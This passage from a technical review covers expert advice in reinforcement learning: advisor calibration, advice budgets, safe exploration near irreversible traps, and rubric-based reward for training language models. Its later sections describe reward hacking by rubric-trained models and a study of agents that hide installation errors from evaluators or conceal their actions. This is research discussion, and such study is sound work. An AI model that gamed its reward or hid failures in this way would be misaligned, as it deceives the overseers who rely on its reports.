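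They also found that forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy were on average less accurate. This is their most awkward finding for subjective logic, because a program that takes u from what advisors say about themselves may give the most weight to the least accurate advisors. In the keypress study, confidence had been a modest guide to accuracy among students and online workers, and a weaker one among the academics.

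Experts can also fail to beat simple alternatives. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports a forecasting tournament in which 86 teams received past data on social trends and made monthly forecasts for the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than a sample of the public or simple statistical models such as the historical mean. Knowledge of the subject did help here, as did basing the forecast on earlier data. A simple model can extend the history of a trend, but a new experiment may have no history to extend. An agent on an unfamiliar lake is closer to the case of the new experiment, where the alternative to an expert's guess is no information.

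### When to act on an early guess

A record of past forecasts gives a better value for u than an advisor's own confidence does. In subjective logic, an opinion with a base rate of 0.5 implies a typical error e, the standard deviation of the success rate around its prediction P, where

e² = P(1 − P)/(2/u + 1)

An advisor who predicts 0.7 at u = 0.2 implies a typical error of about 0.14 and a chance of only 2.5% that the true rate is 0.4 or lower. A designer can also work backwards, using an advisor's past errors to choose u. If predictions near 0.5 have typically missed by 0.15, u should be about 0.2. If they have missed by 0.2, u should be about 0.38. If they have missed by about 0.29, u should be 1, and the advisor's opinion should have no weight.

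Even a fairly unreliable opinion can be worth following if the agent sees the results and can change course. In the earlier example, a correct opinion gains 0.2 of a success per attempt over the familiar option, and a wrong one loses 0.1. For a single attempt, the agent should follow the advisor only if the opinion has more than a one in three chance of being right. Over 100 attempts, a correct opinion gains about 19 successes, while a wrong one loses only about two before the agent abandons it, so a chance of about one in ten is enough.

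That lower threshold no longer applies if the first failure ends the task, as it might for a robot near a stairwell. The agent then has no later attempts to make up for the failure, so it should wait for better evidence unless waiting is also dangerous. When the advice is to avoid something, the agent should still try it occasionally if it could recover from a failure. If it could not, the warning may have to remain untested, and a second advisor with a separate source of information is more useful than another statement of confidence from the first.

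## When should an agent ask for advice, and when should it stop following it?

An expert's time is limited and every call to a language model costs money, so an agent often gets only a fixed number of answers and has to choose when to ask for them. It also has to decide how long to follow each one, because advice that helps early in training can hold the agent back once it has learned something better.

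### Spending a limited budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program teach a beginner by suggesting moves, and capped the number of suggestions. In *Pac-Man* the cap was 1,000, about half the moves in one well-played game, while the student trained for 1,000 games. In *Mountain Car* it was 100. They compared four rules for the teacher:

- Early advising: suggest a move in every state until the budget runs out.
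- Importance advising: suggest a move only where the choice matters a lot.
- Mistake correcting: have the student announce its move, and speak only if the move is wrong and the state is important.
- Predictive advising: do the same, but guess the student's move from its past play.

The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

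On the small frozen lake, with a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect play afterwards, the best move from the start tile is worth 0.59 and the worst, walking into the edge, is worth 0.53. The start tile's importance is therefore only 0.06. On the tile between the two holes in the second row, moving down is worth 0.81 and moving sideways is worth 0, so the importance is 0.81.

In *Pac-Man*, importance advising worked slightly better than early advising in most pairings of teacher and student, and mistake correcting worked better still. Students that could learn only a simple strategy gained a lot even from early advising, and their best teachers gave most of their allotted advice within ten games. Students capable of higher scores did not benefit significantly from early advising. They did best when a teacher like themselves spread its advice over 20 to 100 games.

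The small advantage of importance advising over early advising is weak evidence, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best one. A threshold of 0 makes importance advising identical to early advising, so the best of ten could hardly do worse than early advising. The larger gains from correcting mistakes are harder to explain by the choice of threshold.

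A trained teacher can calculate how important a state is, but a beginner can't, because every move in a blank Q-table is worth 0 and so every state looks equally unimportant. A student that decides for itself when to ask has to use a substitute, such as how unfamiliar the state is or how uncertain its estimates are. Researchers disagree about whether this beats asking at the start. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that early advising works very well, especially with a small budget, because good early examples steady the estimates that later learning builds on. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) calls early advising a strong baseline but reports that it can waste a small budget before the agent reaches critical states, and that triggers based on novelty or uncertainty generally do better.

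### What an answer is worth

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose an agent is choosing between "right" and "down" in two states. In each, it knows the value of "down" and thinks "right" is equally likely to have either of two values.

| State | Value of "right" | Value of "down" | Gain from a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
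| A | 0.50 or 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.46 or 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The agent is far more uncertain in state A, but it should never ask there because it will go right whatever the answer is. In state B, an agent that doesn't ask goes right and collects 0.51 on average. With a perfect answer, it would collect 0.56 half the time and 0.50 the other half, an average of 0.53. It should therefore ask there if asking reduces its reward by less than 0.02.

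The gain also depends on the advisor's accuracy. If the advisor is right 80% of the time about which move is better, the gain in state B falls to 0.01. At 60% it falls to zero, because the agent would expect the two moves to be worth the same even after the advisor says "down".

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, built this reasoning into an agent that can call a language model. Before each call, the agent predicts what the answer might be and what it would do in response. It asks only if

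Δ̂ − β ≥ c

Here Δ̂ is the predicted gain in return, averaged over the possible answers, including unreadable ones and ones the agent would reject. The margin β allows for error in that prediction, and c is the penalty for each call.

After asking for advice, the agent makes the suggested move only if the lowest plausible value of that move is close enough to the highest plausible value of any move, and it expects the move to be at least as good as its own choice.

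### Language models as advisors

Shihab and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where the agent follows simple written instructions. The advisors were two versions of the open-weight language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each agent trained for 60 episodes and could call its advisor up to 60 times per episode. The table gives the averages over 20 runs with the smaller advisor.

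| When the agent asked | GoToObj, return | GoToObj, calls | GoToLocal, return | GoToLocal, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When Δ̂ ≥ c | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| When Δ̂ − β ≥ c | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks, because the model's poor suggestions kept overriding an improving policy. Asking only when uncertain didn't help either, but uncertainty exceeded the threshold in nearly every state, so the agent asked almost all the time. A better-tuned trigger might have done better.

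The selective agent's return on GoToObj rose by about 0.03 with either advisor, an increase of nearly a third from a very low starting point. It made 75 calls to the smaller model and 82 to the larger. On GoToLocal its return did not improve, but it still made about 60 calls, so the rule did not prevent calls on a task where advice was useless.

To test whether the agent chose good moments to ask, the researchers compared it with agents that made the same number of calls at random or as early as possible. On GoToObj with the smaller advisor, it beat random timing by 0.019 ± 0.018. With the larger advisor, the difference was only 0.003. It never did significantly better than the agent that asked early. Most of the demonstrated benefit therefore came from making few calls, with little detectable benefit from their timing. A real advantage from timing is still possible, because the estimated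 lead over early asking on GoToObj was 0.010 ± 0.018, and the top of that range is almost as large as the whole gain over never asking.

The benefit was also temporary. Over 500 episodes, the selective agent's early lead over the agent that never asked shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022. Asking early makes sense when advice mainly gives the agent a head start, and it doesn't require a model of what the advisor might answer.

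The calculation worked better on a simple artificial task, where the researchers could compute the true value of each answer. There the agent asked about once in eight episodes and closed 47% of the gap between no advice and perfect advice. The principle therefore seems sound, and the difficulty seems to be estimating an answer's value on a realistic task. On BabyAI, when the agent predicted a gain from asking, the margin β covered the error in its prediction only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. Fitting the margin separately for such cases raised coverage to 85%. Shihab and colleagues also derived a margin with a mathematical guarantee, but it was larger than any possible gain, so an agent that used it never asked.

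The check on suggested moves did not improve returns. When the researchers corrupted half of the advice, the agent still followed about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and rejected about a third of the good ones. Switching the check off raised returns by 0.022 ± 0.022 on one task and 0.026 ± 0.015 on the other. An untrained agent has only rough estimates for judging its advisor, so a strict check makes it reject much of the useful advice.

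### Following an expert for a few steps

A single suggestion may be too short to teach the agent anything. For example, one braking command does not show it how to cross a busy junction. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* therefore follows its expert for several steps, then must act alone for a while before it can ask again.

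The agent learned to cross junctions without traffic lights in a driving simulator. It asked for advice when either of two measures was high compared with its own recent values. One was the disagreement among several estimates of how the drive would go, which is high in unfamiliar situations. The other was the spread of the bad outcomes the agent predicted for its intended move, which can stay high at a blind junction however much the agent has practised. The budget, meaning the share of training during which the agent could receive advice, was 50% unless the table gives another figure. In testing, the agent drove without advice at junctions it had not seen before.

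| Advice during training | Success, dense traffic | Success, heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| 1 step, then 1 alone | 67% | 53% |
| 5 steps, then 5 alone | 74% | 61% |
| 10 steps, then 20 alone | 66% | 53% |
| 5 steps, then 5 alone, 75% budget | 64% | 47% |
| The same, with early exit | 72% | 59% |

The gain of five to seven points is about as large as the spread between runs. The researchers did only three training runs per setting, and they picked the best setting after comparing several on the test junctions. The harm from a bigger budget is clearer, since success in the heaviest traffic fell from 61% to 47%, a drop several times the spread. The researchers attribute this drop to excessive reliance on the expert. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the position of every vehicle, while the agent had only a camera and a laser scanner. Some of the expert's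 moves would have depended on cars the agent couldn't see, which makes them hard to learn from.

The last row of the table shows results with an added rule that lets the agent stop following the expert early. After t steps of following, the agent takes over if the estimated probability that its own move is better exceeds λρᵗ, where λ and ρ are constants and ρ is below 1. If both are 0.9, for example, the agent needs to be 81% sure after one step but only 53% sure after five. Early exit undid most of the damage from the 75% budget but made results slightly worse at the 50% budget.

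### Reusing old advice

An agent can get more use from a limited amount of advice by storing each answer and reusing it. When Bignold and colleagues had an agent follow stored advice indefinitely, its mistakes accumulated, and gradually reducing its reliance on the advice solved the problem. Their method stored advice for exact states, which seldom recur when a state consists of continuous measurements. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) found that an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot never reused advice stored this way.

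An earlier solution sorted states into groups and stored advice for each group. For the four-legged robot, whose state consists of 105 numbers, the standard method for choosing the number of groups produced only two, so very different postures shared the same advice.

Liang and Cruz instead trained a neural network to summarise the last 16 states, so that situations where a trained teacher acted similarly had similar summaries. The agent looks for stored situations that resemble the current one and combines the advice from the five closest. If there are only a few possible moves, it takes a majority vote. If the moves are continuous quantities, such as the force in a joint, it averages the five suggestions, provided they are similar enough. At first, the agent uses stored advice 80% of the time when it finds a match, and this share falls during training.

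The agent learned faster at first in all four test tasks. On the four-legged robot, it did so while reusing advice about 120,000 times, compared with the grouping method's 142,000, so a high reuse count isn't a good measure of success. Some of the agent's lead may also have come from the summarising network, which had already trained on the teacher's moves.

Later in training, the stored advice hurt performance. On a pole-balancing task with continuous forces, the agent did worse as it kept averaging in unsuitable suggestions. On the four-legged robot, accepting looser matches gave a quicker start but kept the agent from ever settling on a good policy. Liang and Cruz had made the probability of reusing advice fall more slowly than in the earlier method, and they suggest that a faster decline might help.

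Most of these tests used an advisor that was always right. When Liang and Cruz reduced its accuracy to 90% on the four-legged robot, the method was still sensitive to errors, like the older methods. The network retrieves advice for similar situations but has no way to filter out bad advice. Averaging also offers little protection, because a single error shifts the average. If errors are independent and each suggestion is 90% accurate, the majority of a set of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, but 41% of sets contain at least one error.

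### Asking before an irreversible mistake

All of these agents can recover from a badly timed question, because the next episode starts afresh. The regret bounds for untrusted advice also assume a fresh start. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example with two actions to show what goes wrong without this assumption. One action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is always 0. In a second possible world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so no learning method can do well in both. Methods that keep exploring at random eventually fall into every trap they come across.

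Kosoy's agent can let an advisor make a move and observe the result. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current probability, and plans the best course of action assuming that hypothesis is true. The agent makes a planned move itself only if every hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor might make the same move in that state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

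This works if the advisor never makes a move that leads into a trap and, in every state, makes a best move with a probability above some minimum, ε. An earlier version of the result, according to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, needed the advisor's most likely move to be the best one. Under the weaker condition, the advisor could make a best move only 5% of the time and the agent could still learn to act almost optimally, though it would need more observations because it would see a best move about once in 20 handovers.

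If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on handovers grows only about tenfold, and the bound on the average loss per move falls to about a tenth. But the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the list of possible worlds. In its model, each move has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The product reflects how small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each move has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

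Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks for advice on a shrinking share of its moves is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the possible situations fall into 1,000 regions, and the agent can't use the safe action in one region to work out the safe action in another. After 100 questions, it has to guess in at least 900 regions. Each wrong guess may be only slightly dangerous, but the risks accumulate over a long enough run.

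The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the mentor would take action a in a similar situation, taking a in the present one adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. The agent predicts the mentor's action and takes it if it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks. As the run gets longer, the share of moves on which the agent asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

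*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to collecting reward in a world that never resets. The advisor has a different role than in Kosoy's method.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can the advisor make fatal mistakes? | No | Yes, but the agent may copy them |
| Can the advisor make other mistakes? | Yes, if a best move always has some minimum probability | Yes, but the agent may copy them |
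| Whose performance does the agent approach? | That of the best policy | The mentor's |
| What does the agent know beforehand? | A finite list of possible worlds and advisors | The family that contains the mentor's policy |

Neither method protects the agent from an advisor who is wrong about what is fatal. If the advisor believes thin ice is safe and sometimes walks on it, Kosoy's agent will treat walking on it as safe, and the other agent will learn to imitate the advisor.

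The guarantee in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* is also far from practical use. The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of moves and n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million moves would require about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody yet knows how to do in complex environments.

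An agent that asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar will sometimes ask questions whose answers change nothing. These unnecessary questions are easier to justify when a mistake is permanent. If a catastrophe carries a penalty of 100 and a question carries a penalty of 0.01, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the answer prevents a catastrophe exceeds one in 10,000. The BabyAI rule subtracts a margin β, which makes the agent ask less when it is unsure how much an answer would help. This saves money on calls but is dangerous near a trap, where a cautious agent would add the margin instead.

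Sometimes no advisor is available, and the agent needs a safe default. In the driving study, a rule made the trained car brake to a stop whenever its predicted outcomes were unusually spread out. In dense traffic, this raised its success rate slightly, from 74% to 76%. The rule works only if stopping is safe, which is less likely on a motorway than at the entrance to a junction.

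## What changes when expert opinion is the reward itself, as in training language models?

On the frozen lake, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 whatever the advisor believes, so an agent that keeps exploring can eventually discover that the advisor was wrong. Medical answers and essays have no such independent reward, because a program can check a sum or run code but can't look up whether an answer or essay is good. Developers who train language models to write them therefore ask experts, or another model standing in for the experts, to judge each response, and use that judgment as the reward.

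Potential-based shaping and PIES offer no protection here, because both rely on a reward that is separate from the advice. Longer training can make the answers worse, because the model gets better at producing answers that the experts or their stand-in mistakenly reward.

### From a list of criteria to a new policy

Developers can learn a reward from experts' comparisons, as TriTrust does, or they can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Rubric-based training has four steps:

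1. Experts write the criteria for each question, or edit criteria that a language model has drafted.
2. The model in training writes several answers, and a judge model marks whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. A formula turns the marks into a score.
4. A learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word.

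Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula for the score. It adds the weights of the good things the answer contains and the bad things it avoids, then divides by the total weight:

R = (Σ weights of desirable criteria met + Σ weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / Σ all weights

Suppose someone asks a language model, "My father has had chest pain for an hour. What should we do?" The model writes four answers. Answer A only says to call an ambulance. Answer B is long and informative but suggests seeing a doctor this week. Answer C covers everything, and answer D says it is just indigestion.

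| Invented criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lists other warning signs | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Suggests listing his medicines | 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Explains possible causes | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids calling the pain harmless | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

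Most of the studies below use a learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average score, 0.58, from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, 0.30. The results are −0.28 for A, +0.28 for B, +1.39 for C and −1.39 for D. The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in answers with positive results and lowers it for answers with negative results.

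The model learns most from C, the best answer. But it also becomes more likely to write B, which leaves out the only urgent advice, and less likely to write A, which contains it. This happens because three easy criteria worth 2 points each outweigh a crucial one worth 4.

### What physicians' edits add

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers want to know how much of the work a language model can do. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of rubric on the same 7,034 medical questions from real users. For the first, the language model GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question. For the second, physicians corrected those drafts until two of them agreed. For the third, the researchers and physicians condensed recurring patterns in the edited rubrics into 119 general principles, such as giving calm, ordered next steps when a problem might be serious. GPT-5.1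 then turned the principles that fitted each question into criteria.

They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on each set. The first two columns of scores below come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the last two come from another medical test.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
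|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Model's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Physician-edited | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| From principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| From principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On the hard questions, the unedited draft rubrics raised the score by 16.0 points, and the physician-edited rubrics raised it by 17.7. The edits made a larger difference on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 points. Lyu and colleagues also say the edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score was 3.6 points higher with the unedited drafts. The scores are reported without a measure of spread, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

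The drafts also drew on expert opinion. Three physicians had chosen the better of two answers to each question, and GPT-5.1 was given the majority's choice when it wrote the criteria. The comparison therefore measures what physicians' editing adds beyond their choices.

The physicians' work took 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question, and cost about $15,000. Five minutes is very little time for several physicians to compare two answers and check a dozen criteria, and more careful editing might have helped more. The principles extend this work to more questions, much as general advice on the lake covers many states.

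### How far physicians agree

The three physicians who compared each pair of answers were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. If the physicians made mistakes independently and at the same rate, these figures would mean that each picks the better answer 82% of the time and the majority does so 91% of the time. Some of the splits may instead reflect reasonable differences in judgement, which a majority vote hides.

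*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between two groups of physicians on individual criteria. One group was mostly residents and the other mostly more senior doctors. Both judged the same answers by 11 language models to 250 Chinese medical cases, marking each of 30 criteria per case as "met" or "not met", so each group made 82,500 decisions. The researchers compared the marks using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met". Perfect agreement scores 1, and two graders who tossed coins would score about 0.5.

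| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One group of physicians with the other | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with the physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' marks | 0.826 |

A judge model can therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. It was often low when an answer was broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

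The trained judge's higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than a physician. It probably learned from the same physicians' marks on other models' answers, so it may have learned their grading habits. GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians, marking 37% of criteria as met while they marked 51% and 54%. Strictness alone matters little in GRPO, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which answers are above average.

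Physicians also score poorly on such rubrics. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. The language models met 12 to 16, even when GPT-5.1, the strict judge, graded them. The models may have been more thorough, but a rubric that gives a doctor's answer a third of the marks also encourages a model to write much more than a doctor would.

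### When the judge is wrong

A judge that scores most ordinary answers accurately can still be a poor source of reward, because training pushes the model towards the answers that the judge scores too highly. The reward then rises without the improvement it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model with either a weak or a strong judge. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

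| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The Advise method assumes that an advisor's accuracy stays fixed. Here the judge's reliability fell during training, although the judge never changed. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

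The wrong marks were of three kinds, in similar proportions for both judges. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted the right topic without the specific claim. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which its judge gave high scores to answers that simply claimed to be correct. The remedy was to regrade the answers with a judge that had to find supporting text.

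A strong judge is expensive to run on every answer. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and ran a judge that cost 20 times as much only once every 20 steps, as a check. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were only stricter by a constant amount, the two judges' scores would have risen and fallen together.

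One remedy is to leave out a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. Leaving out half of them raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Repeated criteria weaken the effect, because if a rubric states a requirement twice and the program drops each copy independently half the time, at least one copy remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better.

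Random dropping slowed the decline, but the science score still fell by 16 points. Peak scores were similar with and without it, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more. Yang and colleagues needed the expensive judge to identify that moment. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubric's requirements, the difference shrinks. In their four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

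### When the rubric is wrong

Better judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

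Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. They trained each version only once and did not test a rubric with more penalties, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

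*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal and attributes it to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score that such studies usually report. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The table gives averages over three training runs per method.

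| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum made answers four times as long and halved their appropriateness. In one case, the answer ran for more than 2,000 characters before it advised calling the emergency services. Length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness, because shorter answers were hardly any better. The researchers could detect the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it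 by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, gives credit for a group of related criteria only if the answer meets all of them and doesn't trigger a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. In the chest-pain example, suppose one group covers calling an ambulance, listing the warning signs and not describing the pain as harmless, and the other two criteria form a second group. Answer B, which evades the main point, then drops from 0.67 to 0.33. That equals the new average score across the answers, so training no longer makes B more likely. But answer A, which gives only the urgent advice, drops to 0 because it doesn't list the warning signs.

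Even the model trained with ProRubric scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 on appropriateness. A model trained to imitate good answers to such questions scored 66.3. For a developer who cares most about appropriateness, these results favour imitation over any of the rubric rewards.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up the criteria is part of the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for some or all of the rest. Training on the sum also lowered appropriateness in science and dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing.

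Judges without a rubric give weaker evidence because they can disagree sharply. In the same study, two such judges compared science answers from before and after training. One preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, a result that agrees with the physicians' criteria.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. Their fix was to compare answers with each other on each aspect separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

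*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addressed both the choice of criteria and the scoring. It kept a criterion only if three language models had each proposed it independently. This removes one model's odd criteria but not mistakes that all three share, and it also discards valid criteria that only one model proposed. Correct content scored 1 point, missing content 0 and wrong content −1. Yes-or-no marking gives wrong and missing content the same score, so a model loses no points by guessing.

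On the hard HealthBench questions, the trained model scored between 23.6 and 26.0 with rubrics from a single model. The shared criteria raised the score to 32.7, and the penalty for errors raised it to 36.4. However, the model's accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 87% before training to 45% with the shared criteria. It recovered to 75% when training also had a judge compare answers directly if a whole group had the same score. Each result comes from a single training run.

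### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Language models increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and the people or models that evaluate them may see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the reward depends on what evaluators believe the agent did. It describes an agent that installs software and can hide error messages.

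Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators score a visible failed installation −4, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, they think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so they score the log 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. The agent therefore scores better by hiding a failure than by showing it, although the evaluators would consider that worse if they knew. Hiding a failure lowers the agent's score only if the evaluators think the chance that an empty log hides one is more than two-thirds.

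Evaluators can also be too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 but leaves no message, and evaluators who see an empty log think it equally likely that the agent did nothing. They give it 2.5. If the agent produces a long log that annoys the evaluators enough to lower its score by 1 point, it scores 4, so it learns to produce the log even though installing silently would have been better.

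Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: evaluators overestimate the agent's work more, and the work looks better to them.
- Overjustification: evaluators underestimate the agent's work less, but the true result is worse.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Let J be a policy's true average return, J_obs its average return as the evaluators see it, E⁺ the average amount by which they overestimate and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate. Then

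J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. This requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues' theorem therefore concludes that the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their proof assumes that evaluators always see the same thing when the same events occur.

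The training program could try to correct for what the evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an early robot experiment in which a simulated hand moved in front of a ball, and people watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. If the program accounted for this mistake, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré work out when such a correction would recover what people want, but they have not tested it in practice, and it needs a good model of people's beliefs.

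Even a perfect model of the evaluators' beliefs may not be enough to learn what they want. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so nobody can tell from the evaluators' verdicts how much they mind the messages being switched off. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues' correction led to the best policy three times, and they attributed one of those successes to luck.

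Showing evaluators more of the work is a more direct remedy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, found that training on outcomes alone encouraged agents to conceal what they had done, and that checking the full record reduced this. But the record covers only what has already happened, and *RLHS* (2025) points out that evaluators can also mispredict an answer's later consequences. For example, a physician who reads a full medical answer still doesn't see what the patient does next.
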